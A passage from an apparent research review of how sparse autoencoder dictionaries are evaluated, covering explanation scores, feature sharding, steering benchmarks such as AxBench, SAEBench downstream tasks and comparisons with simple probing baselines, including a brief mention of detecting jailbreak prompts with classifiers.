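Across over 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8% on average, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The dominant quarter scored lower in 65.2% of SAEs. The difference is statistically very clear but small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = −0.28).

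The deficit also depends on the SAE design. It was 5.9 points for BatchTopK and 5.1 for TopK, but Gated and JumpReLU SAEs had no significant deficit, and their dominant latents scored slightly higher. Zhang and Wang attribute this to the training settings, which gave these two designs very high L0 values. The median Gated SAE had more active latents per input than the activation has coordinates, so no latent could be very dominant. On artificial activations with controlled sparsity, all 15 JumpReLU SAEs showed a significant deficit, but only 3 of the 15 Gated ones did.

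Other checks support the direction of the effect more than its size. The effect persisted when the researchers compared latents that fired about equally often, and when they allowed longer descriptions. When they used a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the describer, the judge or both, the average deficit on six SAEs ranged from 3 to 19 points. In tests on three larger Qwen3 models, only 42 to 50% of SAEs had a deficit, no more than expected by chance. The claim that dominant latents are generally harder to interpret therefore looks weaker for larger models.

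An ordinary explanation score may still miss the problem in SAEs that have it. Zhang and Wang picked two SAEs with deficits of 11.8 and 9.5 points, and both deficits disappeared when they scored the same latents with a test based only on whether the latents fire.

### One direction, several latents

Zhang and Wang measured redundancy by counting each latent's near-duplicates, meaning other latents whose directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. By this measure, dominant latents were more redundant. In the median SAE, latents in the dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active latent.

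Some of these pairs show what they call feature sharding, in which several latents write almost the same direction but fire in different contexts. A dictionary might have one latent for colour near gendered language and another for colour in some grammatical role, rather than a single latent for colour. Someone tracing the model's computation would then find a different latent each time colour mattered and might never notice the common concept.

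For example, an SAE on Pythia-160M has one latent that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose". Their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, but in a sample of text the latents fired 316 and 57 times and only 7 times together. Adding either direction to the model's activations made the model more likely to predict "aim" after phrases such as "The committee's primary", and the two effects were similar in size.

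Sharding resembles feature splitting, except that the latents point in nearly the same direction. It differs from absorption, where a general latent exists but has gaps. Explanation scores don't penalise sharding, because each shard can have a short and accurate description of its own. Sharding could even raise a dictionary's score, since narrow latents tend to be easier to describe.

It isn't clear how common sharding is. Among pairs with similar directions, 21.5% fired at mostly separate positions, but so did 80% of the matched pairs with dissimilar directions, so separate firing is weak evidence of sharding by itself. Zhang and Wang had a language model read example texts for the candidate pairs. It consistently judged 15.8% of them to be two subtypes of one concept, but about half had too little evidence to assess.

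### Does weighting change the order?

To score a whole dictionary, Zhang and Wang propose a weighted average in which each latent's weight is its mean dominance divided by the total for the sample. If the dominant quarter held 70% of the weight instead of 25%, the average SAE's score would fall by only about one point. But the effect differs between designs, so it can still change a ranking. Their results for each quarter allow a rough comparison between counting all latents equally and counting only the dominant ones:

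| Design | All four quarters equally | Dominant quarter only |
|---|---|---|
| P-anneal | 69.5% (1st) | 67.1% (1st) |
| BatchTopK | 65.9% (2nd) | 61.5% (3rd) |
| Matryoshka | 64.6% (3rd) | 61.6% (2nd) |
| TopK | 63.1% (4th) | 59.2% (6th) |
| ReLU | 61.3% (5th) | 60.5% (5th) |
| Gated | 59.5% (6th) | 60.8% (4th) |
| JumpReLU | 57.9% (7th) | 58.7% (7th) |

Four of the 21 pairs switch order, giving a Kendall's tau of 0.62. The top and bottom designs keep their ranks, while TopK falls two places and Gated rises two. A weighted score would usually fall between the two columns. The table is weak evidence about which design is best, because several of these gaps are well under one point, and the designs have very different L0 values and come from different mixes of models. But it does show that the choice of weights can matter as much as the choice between neighbouring designs.

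Individual SAEs change rank more, and only four are in the top ten both overall and on the dominant quarter. The best SAE on dominant latents, a ReLU dictionary for GPT-2 small, scored 78.2% on them but 72.0% overall, which left it outside the overall top ten. The two scores are clearly related, since unrelated rankings of several hundred SAEs would usually share none of their top ten. But each dominant-quarter score is based on only 20 latents, so some of the difference between the lists is probably noise.

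Weighting also changes how well explanation scores agree with metrics that take less compute. Zhang and Wang built a composite metric from L0, squared error and the share of latents that almost never fire. Its Spearman correlation was 0.71 with the score for dominant latents but 0.36 with the overall score. Even so, the composite's top ten shared only one or two entries with the top ten on the ranking test.

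## Do the dictionaries that are easiest to explain also steer models best?

An explanation score tests whether someone can predict when a latent fires. Many researchers want a dictionary for a different job, which is changing what a model writes. They usually do this by steering. They pick a latent, take its direction v from the decoder, and add a multiple of it to the activation while the model generates text:

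steered activation = x + α·m·v

Here m is typically the latent's largest activation on ordinary text, and α sets the steering strength. If the latent stands for baseball, the model's text should start to mention baseball. If α is too small, the text doesn't change, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent.

There is surprisingly weak evidence that a latent with an accurate description steers the model toward what the description names.

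### How AxBench scores steering

The standard steering test comes from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*. They took 500 concepts per layer from automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope latents and steered the model toward each concept while it answered ten ordinary instructions. A language model then rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether the concept appears, whether the answer addresses the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

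score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The score is 0 if any rating is 0. An answer rated 1 for concept and 2 for the other two gets 1.5. A fluent, relevant answer that never mentions the concept gets 0, though an ordinary average would give it 1.33. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, chose the one that scored best on half of the instructions, and reported its score on the other half.

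These are the averages over two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Steering score |
|---|---|
| Prompting (asking the model to include the concept) | 0.894 |
| LoRA (a light form of fine-tuning) | 0.615 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 |
| SAE latent | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 |

Difference-in-means is a very simple steering method. It subtracts the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it, and steers along the result. It still beat the SAEs, and prompting scored more than five times as high as the SAEs.

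Wu and colleagues suspected that some latents had poor labels, so for the last row they used labelled examples to find the latent that best detected each concept. Detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance, but steering got slightly worse. They still attribute part of the poor result to the automatic labels, which tend to describe single words and miss more abstract concepts.

### Ninety dictionaries, ranked twice

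AxBench compares steering methods, so it doesn't test whether more explainable dictionaries steer models better. Wang and colleagues tested this with the 90 SAEs mentioned earlier, one for every combination of three models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B), five designs and six L0 levels. Each SAE has about 16,000 latents and was trained on a layer near the middle of its model. The researchers drew 100 latents at random from each SAE and averaged those latents' SAEBench explanation scores. They then steered with the same latents, using each latent's description as the target concept.

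The overall Kendall's tau of 0.298 has a 95% interval of 0.159 to 0.419, so a positive link very likely exists among these SAEs, but it is weak. It also varies a lot between groups:

| Group | SAEs | Tau | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 near 50 | 15 | 0.54 | 0.16 to 0.87 |
| L0 near 80 | 15 | 0.35 | 0.00 to 0.63 |
| L0 near 160 | 15 | 0.18 | −0.25 to 0.55 |
| L0 near 320 | 15 | 0.18 | −0.16 to 0.52 |
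| L0 near 520 | 15 | −0.22 | −0.59 to 0.16 |
| L0 near 820 | 15 | −0.05 | −0.44 to 0.38 |
| JumpReLU | 18 | 0.42 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| TopK | 18 | 0.39 | 0.03 to 0.70 |
| ReLU | 18 | 0.36 | 0.03 to 0.65 |
| BatchTopK | 18 | 0.32 | 0.00 to 0.64 |
| Gated | 18 | −0.20 | −0.55 to 0.19 |

The link between ease of explanation and steering is fairly clear at an L0 near 50 and disappears above 500. Gated SAEs are the only design with a negative tau, but their interval includes zero, so there may be no link for them.

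Wang and colleagues use these groups to check for the shared causes described earlier. Each group holds one design choice fixed and lets the other two vary, although they describe the analysis as varying one choice at a time. For example, the 15 SAEs at an L0 near 50 combine five designs with three models, so the tau of 0.54 could partly reflect differences between models. Varying only the design would leave groups of five, too few to conclude much from.

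Sparsity still seems to explain some of the overall agreement. When the SAEs are grouped by L0, the average tau within groups is 0.165, about half the overall figure, and its interval includes zero (−0.029 to 0.359). Across all 90 SAEs, loss recovered has a tau of −0.43 with the explanation score and −0.24 with the steering score. Higher L0 generally improves loss recovered, so sparser dictionaries probably do somewhat better on both explanation and steering.

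The intervals in the table come from the final version of the paper, published at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026. The October 2025 preprint by Wang and colleagues gave the same estimates with very different intervals. For an L0 near 50, it gave an estimate of 0.54 with an interval of −0.37 to 0.37, which doesn't contain the estimate. In a note, Wang and colleagues describe the preprint's subgroup intervals as permutation-based, so these intervals almost certainly show the taus that arise by chance when someone shuffles the steering scores. Such a range can show that 0.54 is unlikely to be luck, but not how uncertain the estimate is.

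### Detecting a concept and producing it

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that some latents mainly detect patterns in the input, while others mainly affect what the model writes next. They attribute AxBench's poor SAE results to researchers choosing latents by what activates them.

Their method starts with the 20 tokens that a latent's direction promotes most when they pass it straight through the model's output layer. The input score is the share of the latent's strongest activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they give the model a neutral prompt ("In my experience,"), amplify the latent strongly, and look at the listed token that now ranks highest among the model's predictions:

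output score = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

They subtract the same quantity without the amplification, which is close to zero on a neutral prompt.

One latent in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Strongly amplifying it makes the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by the right amount makes the model write coherent sentences about a girl's hair.

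Arad and colleagues measured 100 random latents in every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Latents typically had high input scores in the first half of each model and high output scores in the last third. Those in between scored low on both, and few latents anywhere scored high on both. The Gemma SAEs in the 90-SAE study read layers just before the midpoint, where good steering latents seem to be rare. The weak relationship that study found between interpretability and steering might look different in later layers.

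They then repeated part of the AxBench test on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported by AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with selection | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, as reported by AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as reported by AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

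Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but their rerun scored well above AxBench's figures even before they selected latents. Selection alone multiplied the score by about 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. The average after selection also leaves out every concept whose latent failed the test, while the LoRA and prompting averages cover all 500 concepts. So SAEs can steer nearly as well as LoRA for some concepts, which is still much better than AxBench suggested.

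There is also a theoretical reason not to expect firing patterns to predict steering. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, point out that running a model on ordinary text shows only how it responds to the combinations of activations that such text produces. Steering pushes the activation along one direction, possibly to values that no text would produce. Two models could behave identically on every natural input and still respond differently to steering, so in general no score based only on natural inputs can determine steering's effect. This includes explanation scores, which depend only on where a latent fires.

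In one of their examples, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the latent that a statistical test ranks first for this task barely changes the probability, while removing the 23rd-ranked latent raises it to 0.403. They chose this example after seeing the results, but their results across four pairs of models and SAEs are consistent with it. Predictions from the model's gradients got the direction of a removal's effect right in 91 to 97% of cases, while a linear predictor fitted to natural activations was right in 17 to 35%. The linear predictor probably did worse than a coin flip because it uses only the last token, so it predicts no change when a latent fires elsewhere.

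*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that, for several steering methods and tasks, the latents with the highest statistical scores are not the best for steering.

But latents that detect something can also control how a model responds to it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) describes latents that respond when someone edits a green traffic light to red, or adds a stop sign or a pedestrian. Amplifying these latents also tended to make the model brake. This may be easier in a driving model, where seeing a red light should lead to braking, than in a language model, which has no particular reason to write the word "primary" after reading it.

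### Choosing latents by their effect

Wang and colleagues wondered whether latents that can't steer were hiding a stronger link between explanation and steering, so they designed their own way to select latents. It measures how much a latent changes the model's confidence in its next token:

change = −log(top probability with the latent amplified) + log(top probability normally)

Suppose the model's most likely next token normally has a probability of 0.2, and amplifying the latent raises the top probability to 0.6. The change in the negative log of the top probability is 0.51 − 1.61, or −1.10. A latent that makes the model less certain gets a positive value. The test keeps latents from both extremes, so it selects for a large effect of any kind, regardless of the latent's description.

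| Model | No selection | Output score | Token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

Their headline figure is a 52.52% improvement over selection by output score. This is the average difference between the two methods' percentage gains over the unselected score. Dividing their method's score by the score from output-score selection gives improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%.

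Some of the gain is probably luck. For each SAE, the researchers steered with several sets of latents, some containing a single latent, and kept the set that did best. The best of several noisy averages tends to be too high, and they appear to have chosen the set using the same scores they report.

Wang and colleagues then compared the 90 SAEs again. In the preprint, tau fell to −0.069, and they concluded that the gap between interpretability and utility widens among the best steering latents. But the second tau used a different measure, each SAE's percentage gain over its own unselected score. Suppose selection raises an easily explained SAE's score from 0.20 to 0.40 and a poorly explained one's from 0.10 to 0.25. The first SAE steers better before and after selection, but its gain is 100% and the other's is 150%. Explainable SAEs could therefore still steer better after selection, even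 with a tau near zero for gains.

The final version fixes this by using the steering score itself. Tau is then 0.082, with an interval of −0.056 to 0.224, so the conclusion mostly holds, although a weak positive link is still possible. The explanation score still averages all 100 latents, while the steering score covers only the selected few, so the result gives little evidence about whether the more explainable of the selected latents steer better. The small sets also make the steering scores noisier, which pulls tau toward zero.

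Comparing individual latents avoids some of these problems. When Wang and colleagues steered with only the most explainable 10% of latents, the average score fell by about 35% on Gemma-2-2B and 19% on Gemma-2-9B, but rose by 10% on Qwen-2.5-3B.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) found almost no link between a latent's explanation score and its steering success in a TopK SAE on the tiny model Pythia-70M, with a Spearman correlation of 0.060. Adding a penalty on large encoder and decoder weights raised the correlation to 0.144. The penalty also raised steering success from 6.3% to 13.0% without changing the average explanation score, so dictionaries with similar average explanation scores can differ a lot in steering. However, 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalised SAE had no valid explanation and were left out of the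 test. If they all counted as failures, the success rate would be 8.0%, only slightly above the 6.3% without the penalty.

### Steering toward a vague label

Steering scores depend on the label as well as the latent, and a vague label is easier to match. Wang and colleagues give two examples from Gemma-2-2B. One latent, which responds to the symbol pi in mathematical expressions, has a perfect explanation score but a steering score of 0. The other, labeled "words related to actions or processes in various contexts", has an explanation score of 0.57 and a steering score of 1.32.

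They present the second latent as hard to explain but useful for steering. Its sample output is about The Body Shop opening a new branch. Nearly any sentence contains some action or process, so the judge could give full marks for the concept even if steering had done nothing. A latent for pi, by contrast, has to make the model write about pi in answers to unrelated instructions. If broad concepts often get credit this way, steering scores favour latents with loose descriptions, and the test itself causes some of the gap between explanation and steering. Comparing each steered answer with an unsteered one, as Jedryszek and Crook do, would remove much of this advantage.

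Better labels seem to help with steering. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled latents with the tags that users give their own posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. A latent gets the tag "baseball" if it fires often in posts with that tag and rarely in others. After dropping rare tags and latents with very low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches and chose a steering strength for each. Steering with these latents came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several of the sites, though prompting still did better.

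The comparison with LoRA favors the SAE, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's 500 concepts and the SAE score comes from the tags that the dictionary matched best. Prompting also did better on these tags than on automatic labels, which suggests that the tags are easier targets.

Removing the output score from the selection made only a modest difference. With a clear label and a close match, knowing when a latent fires was a decent guide to what it does, which is more encouraging than AxBench's experiment with labelled examples. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that SAEs with high and low L0 steered about equally well. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding, although Jørgensen and Hansen present it as a contradiction. The 90-SAE study found that explanation scores predict steering better at low L0, but a dictionary can steer well even when its explanation score is a poor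 guide.

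## Do downstream tasks agree with one another?

Besides steering, researchers use dictionaries for the five tasks in SAEBench: detecting a labelled concept, changing one fact while keeping another, removing a bias from a classifier, damaging one classifier without harming its neighbours, and suppressing dangerous knowledge. The rankings from these tasks agree moderately when the dictionaries are very different and hardly at all when they are similar. This is weaker agreement than we would expect if some dictionaries had found the model's real features, since those dictionaries should do well on all five tasks.

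### How each task works

Sparse probing is the simplest of the downstream tasks. Karvonen and colleagues average each latent's activation over the tokens of a text, select the k latents that differ most between the two classes, and train a logistic regression (a linear classifier) on them. With k = 1, a dictionary can score well if one latent tracks the concept, even if ten others also respond to it. A newer version, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets instead of five and tunes the classifier more carefully.

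RAVEL covers cities (with their country, continent and language) and Nobel laureates (with their country of birth, field and gender). To make the model place Paris in Japan, the researchers encode "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE and overwrite some of the Paris activations with the Tokyo ones. They decode the result, put it back into the model, and have the model complete sentences about Paris. They train an on/off mask to select which latents to overwrite, using 7,000 examples. Half of the examples train it to change the country, and the other half train it to leave other facts alone. A method with more trainable parameters scored 0.87, which gives a rough ceiling.

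SCR deletes the latents that carry an unwanted signal, such as gender in a profession classifier. To find them, the researchers train a second classifier on gender and select the latents that contribute most to its decisions.

TPP extends the idea to several classes, such as accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers. Each class has its own classifier, and the researchers delete the latents that matter most to one of them:

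TPP = drop in accuracy for the targeted class − average drop for the other classes

If deleting the dentist latents lowers the dentist classifier's accuracy from 95% to 80% and the other classifiers' accuracy from 95% to 93%, the score is 0.15 − 0.02 = 0.13. Real scores are often much smaller. Chanin measured 0.025 for a Gemma Scope SAE with ten latents deleted, so the deletions barely affected the target.

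For unlearning, the researchers compare how often each latent fires on hazardous biology texts and on Wikipedia. They discard the latents that fire too often on Wikipedia, select the 10 or 20 that fire most on the biology texts, and set those to a large negative value whenever they fire. The model then answers multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and about unrelated subjects such as US history. The score comes from the setting with the lowest biology accuracy among those that keep accuracy on the unrelated questions above 99%.

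Karvonen and colleagues point out that RAVEL and unlearning set latents to new values, while SCR and TPP only delete them. Setting a few latents to strong new values can be enough to alter the model's behaviour, even if the concept is spread over many latents. But if gender is spread over 60 latents, deleting 20 of them leaves the classifier with plenty of gender information. A dictionary that splits concepts finely could therefore do well on RAVEL and unlearning and badly on SCR and TPP.

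The tasks also depend on different parts of the SAE. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that every latent fired exactly as before but wrote some other latent's direction:

| Task | Use of the latents | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | Reads them | 0.858 | 0.857 |
| RAVEL | Overwrites them | 0.697 | 0.290 |
| SCR, 10 latents | Deletes them | 0.208 | −0.002 |
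| TPP, 10 latents | Deletes them | 0.046 | 0.004 |

The probing score doesn't change, as expected for a test that uses only the encoder. The other three scores fall sharply, although TPP's drop is weaker evidence because its original score was so low and noisy (±0.029). Two dictionaries with equally good encoders but unequal decoders could score the same on probing and very differently on RAVEL.

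### Conflicts within SAEBench

The clearest conflict is over sparsity. RAVEL and TPP give higher scores to dictionaries with an L0 above 400, but SCR does not. The effect is strongest for TPP, which is odd given how similar TPP is to SCR.

Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a low L0 forces several concepts into each active latent, which makes them harder to separate. This is a reasonable explanation for RAVEL and TPP, but it should apply to SCR too, since SCR also needs separate latents for gender. SCR might differ because of how researchers choose the latents. TPP uses only latents that push toward the targeted class, while SCR also includes latents that push away from it. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

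SCR and TPP also disagreed in a comparison between models. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-1B and on a copy of it with random weights. The SAEs from the trained model scored much better on sparse probing and SCR, as they should, but worse on TPP. The researchers warn against reading much into the TPP result, because classifiers on the random model start out less accurate and TPP measures changes relative to that starting accuracy. SCR has the same weakness, though, and still produced the expected order.

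The best layer also depends on the task. In Gemma Scope, sparse probing improves in later layers, while unlearning works best in earlier ones and scores near zero at the last layer tested in each model. A study that pooled dictionaries from several layers would therefore find that these two tasks disagree, even if they ranked the dictionaries within each layer identically.

Zhang and Wang used the same 246 SAEs to look for properties that predict success on each task. They measured reconstruction by loss recovered and interpretability by the explanation score. They also combined each pair of properties by ranking every SAE on both against SAEs of the same width and model, then multiplying the two ranks, so that only an SAE good at both got a high number.

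| Task | Predictor | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | Reconstruction | +0.971 |
| TPP | Reconstruction | +0.768 |
| SCR | Reconstruction and explanation combined | +0.459 |
| Sparse probing | Reconstruction and explanation combined | +0.258 |
| Unlearning | Explanation | +0.494 |
| Unlearning | Reconstruction | −0.562 |

RAVEL and loss recovered rank these SAEs in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.971. Zhang and Wang argue that a dictionary has to capture an attribute before anyone can swap it, so the quality of its reconstruction limits its score. The test's design probably also raises the correlation. In SCR and TPP, the researchers normally add the SAE's reconstruction error back after editing the latents, so that only the edit changes the activation. In RAVEL they leave the error out, because including it lowered the scores. A dictionary that reconstructs badly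 therefore disturbs the model's answers even when the edit is right.

Differences in sparsity also inflate the correlation between loss recovered and RAVEL, since both rise with L0. The two scores can therefore correlate across the whole collection even though Matryoshka SAEs, which reconstruct slightly worse, score highest on RAVEL among dictionaries of similar L0.

Zhang and Wang had expected dictionaries with interpretable latents and few duplicates to score well on RAVEL and TPP. A combined rank for those two properties correlated negatively with RAVEL at every width, from −0.453 at about 4,000 latents to −0.187 at 65,000. Its correlation with TPP rose from −0.178 to +0.231 over the same range. So both tests partly measure reconstruction, though TPP does so less in wide dictionaries.

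The table also shows that RAVEL and unlearning must conflict. For any three rankings, the correlation between two of them has limits set by their correlations with the third. With a = 0.971 and b = −0.562, these limits are

a·b ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) = −0.55 ± 0.20

The rank correlation between RAVEL and unlearning is between about −0.74 and −0.35 if both figures come from the same SAEs, which seems likely because both tasks used only the Gemma dictionaries. Choosing a dictionary for its high RAVEL score would then tend to give a worse one for unlearning.

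The negative link between unlearning and reconstruction may not be causal. Zhang and Wang think it most plausibly comes from the general conflict between reconstruction and explanation scores. The unlearning score also depends on how a dictionary handles only one subject, because Gemma-2-2B did well enough on only one of the existing question sets.

### Average agreement on four dictionaries

Chanin's 2026 audit directly measured how well metrics agree when ranking SAEs. One panel had four deliberately different SAEs, a BatchTopK and a Matryoshka SAE at an L0 of 50 and another of each at 100. The average Spearman correlation between two metrics' rankings of these SAEs was +0.44 across 30 metrics. The other panel had four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in how many nested sizes the training drew at each step, from one to four, and the average correlation was +0.08 across 17 metrics.

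Chanin included only metrics that differed between SAEs by at least as much as they fluctuated during training, so the low correlation doesn't come from metrics that were mostly noise. If 17 metrics ranked four dictionaries at random, their average correlation would usually fall within about 0.05 of zero, so 0.08 is only slightly more agreement than chance would produce. An average of 0.44 across 30 metrics is far too high to come from random rankings.

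Each average rests on only four dictionaries. Chanin also counted the same test at different settings as separate metrics, such as SCR with 10 and with 20 latents deleted, and included the reconstruction metrics. Different settings of one test usually have a lot in common, which should raise the average, although one-latent and ten-latent probing disagreed on the Matryoshka panel. Average agreement between different tasks may therefore be lower than 0.44.

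Chanin concludes that SAEBench ranks SAEs reliably only when they are obviously different. That seems right on this evidence, and it is awkward for researchers, who usually compare a design with a slightly modified version of itself.

### Scoring the tasks against known features

Agreement doesn't show that a ranking is correct, since two metrics can share a flaw. Chanin also tested sparse probing, SCR and TPP on SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. RAVEL and unlearning need a real language model, so they can't be tested this way.

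Two thirds of SynthSAEBench's 16,384 features form 128 trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, and only one child of the same parent can be active at a time. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of 4,096 latents each, using five designs at each of seven L0 values from 15 to 45. Each SAE has enough latents for only a quarter of the features, presumably the most frequent ones. The rest serve as a control, because a good metric shouldn't reward an SAE for features it has no latents for.

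The two scores of true quality mentioned earlier work as follows:

- Direction match pairs each latent with a different true feature so that the pairs line up as well as possible, then averages their cosine similarities.
- Firing match pairs each latent with the feature whose activity it follows most closely, then measures by F1 how often the two are active together.

The second score penalizes latents that fire too often, so it usually falls as L0 rises, while direction match stays flat or rises slowly. Chanin accepts a metric that tracks either score.

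The tasks imitate the real ones. Probing tasks ask whether a certain feature, or a logical combination of two or three, is active. TPP uses groups of four sibling features, and SCR uses pairs of features from different trees. These are the Spearman correlations across the 35 SAEs, for features within the SAEs' range:

| Task | Setting | Direction match | Firing match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, single features | 16 latents | +0.49 | −0.22 |
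| Probing, combinations | 16 latents | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| TPP | 10 deleted (standard) | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 deleted | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 deleted (standard) | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR | 100 deleted | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR | 500 deleted | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing does best. It tracks direction match, which is a little surprising because it never uses the directions. Chanin's explanation is that the classifier sets its own threshold for each latent, so a latent that fires too often lowers the score only a little, as it does for direction match. This shared insensitivity may be part of why the two agree.

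Probing accuracy can also be too close to its maximum to show much about which dictionary is closer to the true features. With 16 latents, accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, while their direction match ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so all of these dictionaries are some way from the truth. In a separate artificial test, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features.

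TPP at its standard setting has no relation to direction match and a strongly negative relation to firing match. It does better on the control features (+0.42), the opposite of what should happen. Chanin suspects that TPP responds to some mixing between the features an SAE has learned and those it has no room for.

With ten deletions, a perfect dictionary built from the true features got a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, although SCR otherwise looks reasonable at that setting. This is probably because the perfect dictionary needs only one or two deletions to remove the unwanted feature, so the other eight or nine can only do damage. A dictionary that spreads the feature over more latents benefits from more of the deletions. If so, SCR with a fixed number of deletions partly rewards dictionaries for spreading a concept over about that many latents, which is nearly the opposite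 of what it is meant to measure.

The reversal at higher settings is less worrying for SAEBench than it looks. The correlation was still positive at 20 deletions, the number used in SAEBench's main results, and became negative only by 50. Also, deleting 500 latents removes 12% of a dictionary with 4,096 latents but less than 1% of one with 65,000.

Chanin repeated the test on three variations of the artificial data, in which features were active half as often, 1.5 times as often, or with more variable strength. Among the trained SAEs, SCR's correlation with direction match ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. Chanin considers this range too wide to be noise from the choice of tasks. But each variation had only five trained SAEs, and correlations between unrelated rankings of five items typically differ from zero by about 0.5, so this range is weaker evidence than the results from the 35 SAEs.

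TPP does better on the same variations than Chanin's summary suggests. Its correlation with direction match was +0.75, +0.65 and +0.77, compared with +0.18 on the main data. These figures include the damaged and perfect dictionaries, which are easy to tell apart from the rest, so they probably overstate TPP's performance. Still, its failure may be partly specific to one artificial dataset. Chanin also rejects TPP because its score falls during training when more than about 20 latents are deleted. That result comes from a real model, so it doesn't depend on this test.

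### Simple methods that beat every dictionary

These tasks also may not suit dictionaries at all. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes/no datasets, such as one labeling whether a newspaper headline ran on the front page. They compared classifiers trained on 16 or 128 SAE latents with five ordinary methods that read the raw activations, including logistic regression.

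For each dataset, the researchers chose the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data, because picking the best result afterwards would favour whichever method had the most attempts. They then repeated the choice with SAE classifiers among the options. An SAE classifier did best for 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding the SAEs slightly lowered the average test score. The SAEs didn't help on average with scarce data or unbalanced classes either. With mislabelled training data, a direct comparison with logistic regression showed no benefit.

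SAE classifiers often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. One easily named latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99 where 0.5 is chance. Its score fell to 0.64 on French versions of the texts because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all, so it detected less than its name implied.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results on a safety task. They trained classifiers to detect harmful requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B and tested them on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) not seen in training. A linear classifier on the raw activations scored 0.999, and single SAE latents did worse. Using five or more latents closed most of the gap, but the SAE classifiers still transferred less well to the new jailbreaks.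 The team had expected a few interpretable latents to transfer better than a classifier on the full activations. Partly because of these results, it reduced its work on SAEs.

These findings are about whether SAEs are worth using for classification, not whether classification ranks them correctly. The baseline's score is the same whichever SAE is tested, so if logistic regression scores 0.95 and two dictionaries score 0.85 and 0.80, the first dictionary is still the better of the two. The sae-probes test was developed from the datasets on which SAEs lost to baselines, and Chanin found it the most reliable of SAEBench's metrics apart from reconstruction. SCR has the opposite problem, since SAEs do remove some of the bias but a perfect dictionary can score below flawed ones.

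Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, responded to the DeepMind results with a related argument that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not beat an ordinary classifier on new data. He saw the experiments mainly as a test of whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, rather than a test of SAE quality. A member of the DeepMind team replied that slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but a large gap suggests that the SAEs failed to find the right concepts.

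Both points are partly right. An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks. A classifier on latents can therefore do better only if it is less likely to learn misleading patterns. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even the true features might give only a mild advantage. But the SAEs do cause some of the gap. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the activation, it scored 0.048 lower on the new jailbreaks. The loss was 0.039 after they trained the SAE further on chat data. The size of this loss could be a fair way to compare dictionaries, even though a reconstruction can outscore the activation only by luck.

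Even a correct ranking of SAEs can be of little use if nobody would choose an SAE for the task. The ranking is also more useful if the test can distinguish between SAE designs. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs on Gemma-2-2B and found that newer ones did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) add that newer designs don't consistently do better on most of SAEBench's downstream tasks. They suggest training SAEs directly for such tasks, even if reconstruction gets somewhat worse.

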